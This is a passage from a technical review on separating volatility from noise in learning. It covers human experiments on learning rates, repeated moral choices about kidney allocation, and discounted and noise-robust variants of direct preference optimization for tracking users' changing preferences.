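When noise triples and volatility stays at 0.5, the right rate falls from 0.50 to 0.33, but the noise-blind learner's rate rises to 0.84. When volatility triples and noise stays at 1, the right rate rises to 0.69, but the change-blind learner's rate drops to 0.43. Both learners would do better with a fixed rate. Piray and Daw's full simulations produced the same two reversals. The volatile Kalman filter is noise-blind, which is why it went wrong on Ruth's erratic ratings.

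The model also explains two findings about animals that seem to conflict. Hall and Pearce trained rats to expect a shock after a tone, and a few tones without a shock made the rats learn faster afterwards. Yet animals rewarded on only half of trials are slower to give up when the rewards stop than animals rewarded every time. The model treats the missing shocks as volatility because they broke a stable pattern, and the missing rewards as noise because rewards were irregular from the start.

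After a change in what a light predicted, healthy rats learned faster, while rats with damage to part of the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain, learned more slowly, as a change-blind learner would. This is suggestive, but Piray and Daw were explaining existing results, which a model with two adjustable explanations has a good chance of fitting. New experiments were therefore a better test.

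### The bird and the wind

In 2024, Piray and Daw ran that test online with 223 people and then another 420 (*Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*). Players moved a bucket to catch bags of coins dropped by an invisible bird. The bird drifted at random, and the wind blew the bags off course. Each player faced four blocks of 50 bags, in which the bird's steps had a variance of 4 or 49 and the wind's effect a variance of 16 or 64. The instructions explained the bird and the wind, and players knew that both were new in each block, but they had to work out how much each varied.

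In the game, a player's learning rate is how far they move the bucket divided by how far the last bag missed it. In the first sample, rates rose with volatility (t(222) = 5.6) and fell with noise (t(222) = −6.4), and the second sample gave the same result.

Players adjusted their rates in the right direction but by too little, at least for volatility. The right rates for the four blocks range from 0.22 to 0.79, and higher volatility should raise the rate by 0.38 on average. Players raised theirs by at most a third of that. Their rates were generally too high, especially when the bird was moving slowly.

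Players also responded to the order of the bags. Their learning rates rose by about 0.03 after two misses in a row on the same side of the bucket, which suggest that the bird has moved, and fell by about 0.03 after misses on opposite sides. This response to the covariance cue is the best evidence in the study that people separate change from noise instead of reacting to surprise in general. A particle filter that estimates both quantities described 88% of players better than a Kalman filter with settings fixed for each block, and it also outperformed the hierarchical Gaussian filter.

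Some players adjusted in the wrong direction. In the first sample, almost 30% raised their learning rates when noise increased, and 35% lowered them when volatility increased. Piray and Daw describe these as two distinct groups of maladaptive learners. But if players' adjustments followed a single bell curve, the reported t values would imply nearly the same shares, 33% and 35%. Part of the spread must also be measurement error, since each block had only 50 bags. Some of it is probably real, because both groups scored significantly worse than other players in the larger sample.

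### Anxiety and gambling

A person who takes every chance event as a sign that something has changed might be prone to worry. Piray and Daw suggested in 2021 that anxious people have trouble estimating noise, and that the trouble with volatility reported by earlier researchers was a side effect of this. Fang and Piray tested this on 2,532 people who played the bird game and filled in psychiatric questionnaires (*Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*, 2026).

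They classified 349 people as noise-blind and 315 as change-blind. The noise-blind group scored higher on anxiety and depression, and the change-blind group scored higher on a scale that mostly reflected gambling, with smaller contributions from compulsive buying and problem video-game playing. The contrast between the groups was statistically clear (P = 0.004) but accounted for only about 1% of the variance. If both sensitivities followed independent bell curves, with averages like those in the 2024 samples, the same rules would put about one person in eight in each group. The actual shares were 14% and 12%, so the group sizes don't show that there are separate types of learner.

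The analysis of the whole sample gives the theory less support. People with more anxiety and depression had slightly higher learning rates overall, but their response to noise did not differ significantly from other people's (P = 0.43). People who scored higher on the gambling scale raised their learning rates less when volatility increased, and the same happened in two further games with 723 people from the same pool. So there is some evidence that people with higher gambling scores are slow to react to change, but little that anxious people mistake noise for change.

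### When players have to work out the game themselves

*Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty* (Pulcu and Browning, 2025) got a different result with 70 people. On each trial, players chose between two shapes and then saw how much money each shape would have won and lost them, up to £1. In volatile blocks, the average amounts jumped every 9 to 15 trials, while in stable blocks they stayed the same. Individual amounts scattered around the average with a standard deviation of 5 in quiet blocks and 35 in noisy ones, on a scale of 0 to 100. The researchers chose these values so that volatility and noise produced a similar range of amounts, and players had to use the order of the amounts to tell the two apart. They told players that the best option might change, but not that the blocks differed in volatility and noise.

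People's learning rates rose with volatility (P < 0.001) but showed no overall response to noise (P = 0.43). When volatility was low, more noise raised them (P = 0.03). An ideal learner given the same amounts lowered its rate when noise increased, so the amounts contained enough information to make that adjustment.

The ideal learner spreads its beliefs over 20 levels of volatility and 20 of noise. To find out what the players were doing, Pulcu and Browning reduced the number of levels, sometimes to just "high" and "low", until the learner's choices best matched each player's. The best match had fewer levels for noise than for volatility, and this coarser learner often attributed noisy trials to high volatility. When the researchers sorted trials by its estimates instead of the true settings, players' learning rates rose with volatility and fell with noise. On this account, the players responded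 sensibly to a bad estimate of the noise.

That argument is partly circular, because the researchers had fitted the coarse learner to the same choices it was supposed to explain. So they also checked it against the pupil size of 36 of the players, since pupils tend to widen when people revise their beliefs. Pupils were larger when the coarse learner estimated high volatility or low noise, as the account predicts. But once the researchers allowed for the ideal learner's estimates, the coarse learner's noise estimate explained only slightly more of the variation in pupil size (P = 0.04), and its volatility estimate explained no more.

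*The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (McCoy and Lawson, 2025) describes a simpler game in which noise also pushed learning rates the wrong way. Eighty people looked for a coin under a blue or an orange cup. The better cup switched three or seven times in 135 trials and was less reliable in noisy blocks. When volatility was low, noise raised the rate at which people learned from rewards. More anxious people also switched cups more often after a loss when noise was high, which fits the 2021 theory. In a replication with 160 people, however, anxiety instead affected how often players stayed with a cup after a win.

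### Jumps and gradual drift

The kind of change people expect also matters. *Environmental dynamics shape human learning*, a study in the journal eLife, compared jumps with gradual drift in two experiments with 30 people each. Players aimed a paddle at the spot where they expected a star's next beam to land. A narrower paddle earned more points but missed more often. The average direction of the beams jumped in one experiment and drifted in the other, while their scatter switched between low and high. The instructions explained all of this.

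In the jump experiment, players' learning rates rose sharply after large errors, and all 30 behaved more like an ideal learner that expects jumps than like one that expects drift. In the drift experiment, only three did. The paddle width players chose also directly showed how noisy they thought the beams were. They used the wide paddle more for only about two beams after a jump in direction, but for nearly ten after an increase in scatter. They could evidently tell a new direction from noisier beams, even though both cause large errors at first. In eLife's assessment, the evidence is solid for most of the conclusions and incomplete for some.

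The study also found that noise can raise the average learning rate of an ideal learner. For an error of a given size, the ideal rate is lower when there is more noise. But more noise also produces more large errors, and a learner that expects jumps gives large errors a lot of weight. In the jump experiment the second effect was stronger, so a higher average rate in a noisy block is not always a mistake.

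### Why the results conflict

The table sets the main experiments side by side.

| Study | People | Kind of change | Instructions described both change and noise? | Learning rate when noise rose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Piray and Daw, 2024 | 223 and 420 | Drift | Yes | Fell |
| Fang and Piray, bird game | 2,532 | Drift | Yes | Fell |
| Fang and Piray, two-choice games | 723 | Jumps | Yes | Fell |
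| *Environmental dynamics shape human learning* | 30 and 30 | Jumps or drift | Yes | Fell, for errors of equal size |
| Pulcu and Browning | 70 | Jumps | No | No overall effect; rose at low volatility |
| McCoy and Lawson, first experiment | 80 | Jumps | Only that the better cup might change | Rose for rewards at low volatility |

Piray and Daw suggested that Pulcu and Browning found no effect of noise because their outcomes were binary, but this can't be right, since players saw graded amounts of money. People also seemed able to lower their learning rates in response to noise when outcomes really were binary, both in *Inferring the causes of noise from binary outcomes* and in Fang and Piray's two-choice games. The evidence from those games is weaker than the P values suggest, though, because Fang and Piray calculated the learning rates from a fitted model that can itself adjust to noise.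 In the bird game, they could measure the rates directly from how players moved the bucket.

Sample size better explains the missing overall effect. Pulcu and Browning's ideal learner responded much more strongly to volatility (F = 422) than to noise (F = 21), so the noise in their game required only a modest adjustment. If players had responded to the two in the same proportion, the F value for noise would have been about 1, far too small to detect. But a small sample doesn't explain why noise raised learning rates when volatility was low, or why McCoy and Lawson saw something similar.

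*Environmental dynamics shape human learning* offers an explanation for that. Players who knew little about the game may have expected jumps, and noise produced many large errors that looked like jumps. The study describes the averages in Pulcu and Browning's game as drifting, but they jumped in the volatile blocks, so players had good reason to expect jumps. Some of what looks like misreading noise could then be reasonable caution. Fitting the same choices with a learning model that assumes jumps would help settle this.

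Another possibility is that part of the players' response to noise was counted under the wrong parameter. Pulcu and Browning estimated learning rates from choices, as did McCoy and Lawson, and both studies found that noise made choices less consistent with what players had learned. It is hard to tell a person who learns cautiously from one who chooses erratically. This probably doesn't fully explain the result, because Pulcu and Browning got the same pattern after controlling for consistency.

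The difference in instructions best fits the results in the table. People lowered their learning rates in every study that told them about both change and noise, and failed to do so in the two that did not. Payzan-LeNestour and Bossaerts's uninstructed players missed the jumps in their game, which is consistent with this pattern. But the studies also differ in their games, measurements and researchers, and none ran the same game both with and without the explanation. If the instructions are what matters, the lesson for AI is that a value-learning system whose designers leave noise out of its assumptions will treat erratic feedback as change.

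### Learning rates remembered from earlier visits

People can also learn a suitable learning rate from experience. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2026) had 50 people play a game in which they fished for crabs at six places around an island. At some places the crabs' average position varied a lot between visits but individual catches were close to it, so players needed a high initial learning rate. At others the average varied little and the catches were scattered, so players needed a low one.

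The researchers kept the sum of the two variances constant, so the first catch of a visit was equally surprising everywhere. Any difference in how far players then moved their cage had to come from what they had learned on earlier visits. Players moved it further at the places with little noise, and this difference was clearer in a second experiment with 53 people. Within each visit, learning rates also fell as players became familiar with the crabs' position. In both experiments, the best model gave each kind of place its own starting learning rate and then adjusted the rate after each prediction error.

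An assistant could do the same, with a low starting rate for Ruth's diet and a high one for tonight's dinner. This would help most when she has given only a few ratings, because volatility and noise are then hardest to tell apart.

### How far the results carry over

There is still little evidence that the brain keeps separate estimates of volatility and noise. The 2007 experiment found a signal that followed volatility, but the experiment did not vary noise independently. Pulcu and Browning write that they know of no study that varied both and found a distinct brain signal for each. They interpret their own pupil data as a sign of general belief updating. Simoens and colleagues scanned players in their second experiment and found that patterns in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, differed more between places that called for different learning rates. This result is a correlation,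 and the places differed in both the spread of the averages and the noise.

A larger gap separates these games from human preferences. The players tracked a bird, a beam or a payoff for a few minutes at a time, and the experimenter had set the right answer. The results show how people learn about a changing world, but not how often people's values change, whether they change gradually or suddenly, or how noisily people report them. Ruth's taste may drift over months, and no experimenter can look up what it really is to check an assistant's estimate.

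Machines also should not copy human learning rates. Players in the bird game updated too fast when little was changing, and many adjusted in the wrong direction. Even a rate that was perfect for the bird would be wrong for Ruth unless her taste had the same ratio of volatility to noise. To estimate that ratio for preferences, researchers need to ask the same people the same questions repeatedly and see which answers change.

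## A kidney-allocation study: changed moral preferences or noisy answers

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeatedly asked people the same moral questions. In each question, participants chose which of two hypothetical patients would get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight features, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain, how long they had waited and whether they had committed violent crimes.

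Participants were members of the public. Each session had 60 comparisons and took about 22 minutes. Sessions were 45 hours apart on average. Of the 1,227 people who passed the attention checks, 404 completed at least three sessions and 132 completed all five. The study ran for up to two weeks per person, though those who completed all five sessions took just over eight days on average.

Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and swapped the patients' positions so that people would be less likely to recognize the repeats. Two of the six were meant to be easy, with seven features favouring one patient and one favouring the other. The other four were more evenly balanced. In one of them, patient A was obese and had no children, but didn't drink and had no convictions. Patient B had a normal weight and three children, but drank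 one alcoholic drink a day and had two convictions for violent crime.

The design follows a smaller study of kidney choices, *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), which had fewer than 50 participants. Participants changed their answers to controversial scenarios 10–18% of the time on average, and more often when they found the decision difficult or took longer over it. The spread around these averages was 14 to 15 percentage points, so some people hardly ever changed an answer while others often did.

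### Response stability and model stability

Keswani and colleagues measured stability in two ways. The first, response stability, is the share of a person's answers to a repeated scenario that match the answer they gave most often. Someone who picks patient A nine times out of ten scores 0.9. On average, people changed their answers 6–20% of the time, depending on the scenario, and the rate was higher for hard cases.

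That range understates how inconsistent people were. If someone departs from their usual answer 20% of the time, two of their answers picked at random will differ 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Someone who flipped a coin for each of six to ten answers would score about 0.62 to 0.66 on average, rather than 0.5, because one patient usually comes out ahead by luck. That score looks like a change rate of only 34–38%. On the hardest scenarios, people's answers were therefore closer to random guessing than to full consistency.

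Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers were not just random noise, because they were more common when people found a scenario difficult, weighed more features or thought for longer. The link with difficulty is weak evidence, since noise would produce it too. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person with fixed preferences picks the lower-scoring patient 6% of the time when the score gap is 2.75, and 20% of the time when it is 1.4. Fixed preferences and smaller score gaps could therefore account for the whole range.

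Model stability measures whether a person's way of deciding has changed. The researchers fitted a logistic model to each session's 60 answers, which gave a weight for each feature. They then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons and calculated

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two models agree on 80% of comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, the score is 0.6. This measure can detect a change in what someone cares about even if none of the six repeated scenarios reveals it.

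A low score doesn't prove that anything changed, though, because 60 noisy answers can't pin down eight weights very precisely, so even two models of the same unchanged person will disagree. However, ordinary noise is a poor explanation for agreement that falls as the time between sessions grows, and agreement did fall, but only slightly. The rank correlation between model stability and the time gap was −0.12 (P < 0.001), so differences in the gap account for between 1% and 2% of the variation in ranks. Drift may not explain all of this decline. A person's longest gap always includes their first session, when they were still getting used to the task, and people who took long breaks may have been less consistent to begin with.

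### Using repeated questions to measure noise

The questions repeated within each session are a better way to separate noise from change. Two answers to the same question in one session are at most about twenty minutes apart, so if they differ, noise is the most likely reason. Answers from different sessions can differ because of noise or because the person's preference has changed. The extra disagreement between sessions is therefore an estimate of how much preferences changed.

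The numbers in this example are invented. Let W be the chance that two answers from the same session differ, and B the chance that two answers from different sessions differ. If each answer has a chance e of being a slip, then W = 2e(1 − e). If c is the chance that the person's real preference has flipped between the two sessions, then

B = (1 − c)W + c(1 − W)

which rearranges to

c = (B − W) / (1 − 2W)

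| | Mostly noise | Mostly change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers differ within a session (W) | 18% | 2% |
| Answers differ between sessions (B) | 22% | 22% |
| Chance that an answer is a slip (e) | 10% | 1% |
| Chance that the preference flipped (c) | 6% | 21% |

The disagreement between sessions is the same in both columns, but the preference flipped more than three times as often in one as in the other. Response stability would barely distinguish the two columns, because it pools all of a person's answers. Two answers in each of five sessions make 45 pairs, and 40 of those pairs combine answers from different sessions.

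Keswani and colleagues report no separate figures for disagreement within sessions, even in their appendix, so their paper doesn't show how much of the 6–20% is noise and how much is change. They have published their data, though, so anyone could do the calculation. The 404 participants produced nearly 10,000 within-session pairs before answers with unusual response times were removed, which is enough for a precise average. But each person supplied at most 30 pairs. With 30 pairs, an estimate of 18% has a standard error of about 7 points, which is too large to tell 18% from 22%. An assistant would probably have to estimate the noise from many users' answers and then adjust that estimate for each user.

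The calculation is simpler for numerical ratings. Suppose Ruth's assistant occasionally asks her to rate the same answer twice in one day. Her taste has hardly had time to change, so the difference between the two ratings has variance 2r. The difference between ratings ten days apart has variance 2r + 10q. If those variances were 2 and 2.5, then r would be 1, q would be 0.05, and the Kalman filter's learning rate would be 0.2. The drawback is that Ruth has to rate some answers more than once.

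Repeated questions can also mislead. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, noise looks smaller than it is and change looks larger. Some noise also lasts for a whole session. A participant who is tired on Tuesday might give the same careless answer twice and return to their usual one on Thursday, and the formula would count that as a change of preference. Comparing sessions a short time apart with sessions a long time apart helps distinguish passing moods from lasting changes, because only lasting changes accumulate.

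### Four groups of participants

Keswani and colleagues looked for different kinds of change by splitting the participants into four groups at the median of each stability measure. They also measured how many features each person seemed to rely on in each session.

| Answers | Models | People | Proposed mechanism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Started with a simple rule and relied more and more on the most important feature |
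| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Simplified in the same way, but started with a more complex rule |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Kept weighing many features, with little lasting change |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Kept changing how much each feature mattered, or answered more randomly |

The evidence that the least stable group changed its priorities is weaker than it looks. The researchers cite a correlation of 0.74 between session number and "model shift", a measure of how much the importance of each feature has changed. But model shift adds up the squared changes from each session to the next, so it can never go down. Someone with fixed preferences and noisy answers would also show a rising trend. This group also answered faster than people with unstable answers but stable models, which fits careless answering at least as well as changing values.

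The grouping may partly reflect how many sessions people completed. The formula for a person's overall model stability adds up the agreement between consecutive sessions, so unless the researchers adjusted for the number of sessions, someone who did three would tend to score lower than an equally steady person who did five.

AI models did predict some groups' choices better than others'. The researchers trained a small neural network, based on the Bradley–Terry model, on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 0.16 higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. When they fine-tuned GPT-2, an early language model, on everyone's answers together, the difference was only 0.05, but the error rate was higher in all four groups. Neither result is evidence of drift, because erratic answers are hard to predict even if the preferences behind them never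 change.

A second test gets closer to drift. The researchers trained a model on one session and checked whether its predictions got worse over the later ones. For the least stable group they clearly did after training on the first, third or fourth session, but not after training on the second (P = 0.06). The regression in the appendix of Keswani and colleagues gives a sense of the size. For models trained on the first session, and assuming natural logarithms, it implies these error rates:

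| | 10 questions after training | 240 questions after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Most stable group | 15% | 17% |
| Least stable group | 27% | 31% |

Most of the difference between the groups appeared almost immediately, and four more sessions added only about two points. This suggests that the least stable people were hard to predict mainly because their answers were noisy or their rules were too complicated to learn from 60 answers. Drift seems to have mattered less. For questions like these, over a week or so, a system would probably do better to average a person's answers across sessions than to follow the latest session.

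### Why the choices did not reveal the reasons

Even where a change was fairly clear, its cause couldn't be determined from the choices. People with stable answers came to rely more on their most important feature. They may have got tired and taken a shortcut, or they may have worked out what they really cared about. Either would lead to the same choices, but Keswani and colleagues suggest that a system should generally ignore the shortcut and follow the considered view.

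Asking people to explain their choices can help distinguish changed preferences from noisy answers. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people about similar kidney choices. While giving their reasons, four changed their minds about whether a feature mattered. One had said a patient's working hours shouldn't count, then began to treat them as a sign of quality of life after the transplant. Judged by the choice alone, this would have looked like an inconsistency. Six people were unsure of their judgments, and some wanted more information about the patients. Such people might fill the gaps with different assumptions on different days, and so answer differently without any change in their values.

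Explanations are also imperfect evidence, because the interviewer's questions may have prompted some of the changes and people don't always describe their own decisions accurately. In the larger study, participants with stable answers tended to say that more features mattered to them than their choices suggested. Some changes may not have a reason. Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save others, with answers to two questionnaires about morality. Reasons could not easily account for the changes in people's judgments.

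### From kidney choices to everyday feedback

The study can't show how fast moral preferences change in general. Nothing happened between sessions that would give people a reason to change their minds, and eight days is a short time for values to shift. But most laypeople have probably never had to think about who should get a kidney, so they may have been forming their views during the study. A transplant doctor might answer more consistently. The patients were also hypothetical, so careless answers harmed nobody. Two thirds of those who passed the attention checks did not complete three valid sessions. The people who stayed were probably more careful than average, so the study probably understates the noise in people's answers.

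Everyday feedback to AI systems may be just as noisy. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people chose between the same pairs of assistant responses twice, three days apart, and preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. Fixed preferences would produce that rate if each answer had a 20% chance of being a slip. Real changes in preference could also produce it, and the study can't distinguish between the two explanations because it didn't repeat any comparisons on the same day.

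Such repeats are rare in developers' training data. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for them in the PRISM dataset and found that one person had scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. They call such answers non-attitudes, meaning that the person has no real opinion and answers only because someone asked. Of 44 cases in which a person's scores for an identical exchange differed by at least 15 points, they classified 25 as non-attitudes. The right learning rate for these is zero because there is no preference to track.

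Giving less weight to people whose answers are noisy can change a system's estimate of what the group thinks. In a second dataset, in which people rated how harmful various prompts were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the more consistent raters gave scores about 13 points higher on a 100-point scale. Removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. A system that learned more slowly from noisy people would therefore form a stricter idea of what the group considers harmful.

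Keswani and colleagues suggest giving more weight to recent choices if people's preferences have really changed, and using training methods that tolerate errors if their answers are random.

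## Giving recent feedback more weight in training: non-stationary preference optimization

Training methods of both kinds exist, and both are small changes to the loss function of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains a language model on human comparisons without first building a separate reward model.

### How DPO works

Developers want a model whose answers score well but which stays close to the model they started from, the reference model. The usual goal is to maximize

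average score of the answers − β × distance from the reference model

Here the distance measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and β sets the price of moving away. For any given scores, the best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(score / β) and rescales the results to sum to one. Solving for the score gives

score = β × log(new probability / reference probability) + constant

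The constant is the same for every answer to a prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model only the gap between two scores matters, so the constant drops out. Any language model therefore already implies a score gap between two answers A and B:

h = β × [log(new / reference probability of A) − log(new / reference probability of B)]

If a person picked A, the DPO loss for that comparison is

loss = log(1 + exp(−h))

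The loss is 0.69 when h is 0, 0.13 when h is 2 and 2.13 when h is −2. Training lowers the total loss by making chosen answers more probable relative to rejected ones. Each comparison has a weight of 1 / (1 + exp(h)) in the update, so pairs the model has in the wrong order have the most effect.

Because the data has no dates, DPO, like a reward model, would learn Ruth's pooled 65% preference for short answers, which she had in neither March nor April. A dataset built up over years has the same problem on a larger scale, because new information, cultural trends and a changing pool of annotators can all change the recorded preferences.

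### Discounting old comparisons

The first method for training language models on such data came from Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, a paper they first released in 2024. They start from a Bradley–Terry model whose scores depend on the date. Statisticians had already used such models for sports tournaments. Son and colleagues don't describe how the scores move. They fit only today's scores, and multiply the DPO loss of each comparison by a discount that depends on its age:

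total loss = sum over all comparisons of γ^age × DPO loss

In non-stationary DPO, a comparison's age is the number of periods between it and the newest data, and γ lies between 0 and 1. As γ approaches 1, the method becomes ordinary DPO.

Several of the experiments use γ = 0.95, so a comparison loses half its weight in 13.5 periods. The weights of all periods add up to 1 / (1 − 0.95) = 20, so each period's share of the total is 0.05 × 0.95^age. A delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05 gives past observations exactly these weights, with a memory of about 20 periods. For a quantity that follows a random walk, this learning rate is best when the variance of each step is about 1/380 of the noise variance.

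The length of a period matters as much as the discount. At 0.95 per day, a comparison loses half its weight in two weeks, while at 0.95 per month this takes more than a year. Suppose Ruth spreads her comparisons evenly over two 30-day months. A discount of 0.95 per day gives April 82% of the weight, and the fitted share of short choices drops from 65% to 49%. The estimated score gap is then 0.05 in favour of long answers, while her real gap in April is 0.4. A discount of 0.90 per day raises the estimated gap to 0.32.

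### A limit on the error

Son and colleagues also prove a limit on the method's regret, which is how much average score the trained model loses compared with the best model for today's preferences. The limit depends on how much preferences have drifted in total. Let θ(t) be the list of d numbers that describes the best model for the preferences of period t. The total drift must not exceed a ceiling B, which they call the variation budget:

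sum over all periods of |θ(t + 1) − θ(t)| ≤ B

This is the length of the path that preferences have travelled. Someone who changes her mind and then changes it back ends where she began but has used the budget twice. With T periods and n comparisons, they set the discount to

γ = 1 − √(B / (dT))

and the regret is then at most proportional to d × √B × n^(−1/4), leaving out logarithmic factors. For a fixed B, halving this limit takes 16 times as many comparisons. Comparable results for preferences that never change need only four times as many.

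If preferences keep drifting at a steady pace, B grows in proportion to T. Since n also grows with T, the limit as stated then gets worse as data accumulate. The limit combines an error from limited data with an error from lag, and both level off when calculated separately. That is more plausible, because old comparisons should stop helping rather than do increasing harm.

The proof assumes that training adjusts only the weights on a fixed set of features, as if it changed just the last layer of the model. Each period must supply a similar number of comparisons, and the reference model's answers must be varied enough to cover what people might want. The developer must also know B in advance, which is the hardest condition to meet in practice.

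The formula gives a sensible answer in a simulation where B can be calculated. Son and colleagues tracked eight numbers that stayed constant for the first third of 100 periods, rotated to new values during the second third, and then stayed there. The path is about 3.1 long, so the recommended discount is about 0.94. A single jump between the same two points would be 2.8 long and give almost the same discount, so the formula makes little distinction between gradual and sudden change. It also has no term for noise, although the Kalman filter's learning rate depends on noise as much as on volatility.

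### Tests with simulated drift

In that simulation, each period supplied 20 comparisons. Son and colleagues compared their discounted method with ordinary DPO and with a sliding window, which uses only the most recent periods. Ordinary DPO did worst. The discounted method predicted more than 80% of preferences correctly for any γ from 0.5 to 0.97. The best sliding window eventually did as well but needed more training steps, and windows that reached back into the period of change did worse. The wide range of good discounts is encouraging, though a model with only eight numbers to learn can forget a lot of data and still predict well.

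They then trained the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on three datasets with artificial drift. The first used survey answers on global issues, and its preferences shifted gradually from those of people in the United States to those of people in Germany, Japan or Brazil. With discounting, the model predicted more than 60% of the final preferences correctly, compared with about 55% with methods that ignored time. Adding the period number to each prompt hardly helped, perhaps because the test period's number never appeared in training.

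For the second dataset, a reward model labelled the comparisons up to a certain period and a different reward model labelled the rest. The researchers varied the date of the switch and the share of comparisons on which the two disagreed. With a discount of 0.95, the new labels carry far more weight than their number would suggest:

| First period with new labels | Share of comparisons with new labels | Their share of the weight |
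| --- | --- | --- |
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

This explains the results. When most labels had changed, ordinary DPO learned the old preferences because they dominated the data. The discounted version stayed above 50% accuracy in every condition, and its lead reached 20 percentage points when the change came late. When no more than 70% of the labels had changed, the two methods did about equally well. The table also implies that, even with a discount of 0.95, new comparisons need 14 periods to outweigh the old ones after a complete reversal.

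In the third dataset, the labels first rewarded helpfulness and later rewarded safety. Discounting again won, by more than 10 points when the change was gradual. But for the sudden changes Son and colleagues calculated the discount from the date of the change:

γ = 1 − log(100) / (100 − period of the change)

This gives 0.91 for a change at period 51 and 0.76 for one at period 81. A developer whose users' preferences are drifting would not know when the change happened, so these results show how well discounting works with a well-chosen rate, but not how to choose it.

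Son and colleagues also ran a test with no drift, in which discounting matched ordinary DPO. Their conclusion that discounting does no harm when preferences are stable is too broad. With 10,000 comparisons over 100 periods, a discount of 0.95 leaves about as much information as 3,900 equally weighted comparisons. If that loss made no visible difference, the dataset was probably larger than the task needed. The labels also came from a reward model, which doesn't vary from day to day as a person does. A single user supplies far fewer comparisons, with noisier labels.

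### Correcting for wrong labels

Discounting treats age as the sign of a bad comparison. If people simply make slips, a comparison from this morning is as likely to be wrong as one from last year. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, assume that a fraction ε of the labels, less than half, are the wrong way round at random. When the data show A beating B, their loss is

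[(1 − ε) × loss if A won − ε × loss if B won] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the subtraction cancels the effect of wrong labels, so the expected loss is the same as with clean labels. Suppose the person prefers A, and the label is right with probability 1 − ε and wrong with probability ε. Averaged over both cases, the terms for B winning cancel, and the term for A winning has the coefficient [(1 − ε)² − ε²] / (1 − 2ε), which equals 1.

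By their analysis, training needs roughly 1 / (1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as it would with clean labels, where ε is the fraction of labels that are wrong. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are wrong, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

To test the method, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write positive film reviews after swapping 40% of the labels at random. A sentiment classifier rated the reviews from 0 to 1. Ordinary DPO averaged 0.88 and the corrected loss averaged 0.99, the same as DPO on clean data. An older remedy scored 0.83. It adds the second loss instead of subtracting it, which makes the model less confident. The researchers knew the right ε because they had set the error rate themselves, but they say developers would have to tune it in practice. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes another loss for swapped labels, and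 it also has a setting that may need tuning for each application.

Each correction can make results worse when the other problem is present. In Ruth's two months of comparisons, 65% of choices favoured short answers. The noise correction with ε = 0.2 treats some of the disagreement as slips and raises the estimated share to (0.65 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 75%. The score gap in favour of short answers grows from 0.6 to 1.1, although by April she prefers long ones. In the late-change test, where up to 80% of the labels were out of date, no ε below one half could have recovered the new preferences.

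Now suppose that Ruth's taste never changed, and that she makes one comparison a day and picks the short answer 65% of the time. If each comparison's weight is multiplied by 0.95 every day, the estimate is only as precise as a plain average of 39 days. Its standard error stays near 8 percentage points however long she uses the assistant, while that of an equally weighted average falls to 2.5 points after a year. Discounting also doesn't correct for her slips, which make a real preference look weaker than it is.

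A developer can combine the two corrections by multiplying the noise-corrected loss by the age discount, but must then set both ε and the discount rate. If ε is too low, the leftover noise may look like drift and make a faster discount seem necessary. Estimating volatility and noise jointly is meant to prevent this confusion.

### What a learned discount would need

Non-stationary DPO applies one fixed discount, γ, to the whole dataset. A hierarchical volatility model would instead estimate γ from the data and keep revising it, lowering it after a run of surprising comparisons and raising it again once predictions improved. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists learning how to adapt to changing preferences as a direction for future research.

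A simple intermediate approach is to hold back the newest comparisons, train models with several discounts, and keep the discount whose model best predicts the held-back comparisons. This needs only timestamps, but it gives everyone the same discount and can detect a change only after enough new comparisons have arrived.

To do better, developers would also need to know who made each comparison. Among public datasets, Chatbot Arena collects anonymous votes and Anthropic's helpful-harmless data has no user identities. A shift in such data could mean that people changed their minds or that different people took part. Repeated questions, like those Keswani and colleagues asked about kidney patients, would show how much of a person's inconsistency is noise. Response times may also help. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) argues that choices alone are not enough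 for a reward model to adapt correctly to new preferences, and adds response time to measure how strong each preference is. A reversal on a question that someone used to answer instantly would be better evidence of change than a reversal on one she always found hard.

The discount on older feedback should also differ between topics. If a user now wants longer answers but still likes an informal tone, a single fast discount also reduces the weight of their earlier feedback on tone, which still applies. *Overcoming State Inertia* (2025) varies the weights in the DPO loss over the turns of a conversation, but bases them on each turn's position, not on what has changed.

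*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) describes the closest attempt at selective forgetting. A small neural network predicts how a user would rate several candidate responses, and the system shows one of them. It favours responses with high predicted ratings and gives uncertain ones a bonus that grows with the network's recent prediction errors for that user. Each rating normally reduces the uncertainty about responses with similar features. If the prediction error is larger than the running average for that user, the system raises the uncertainty again, but only for the features of the response it got wrong.

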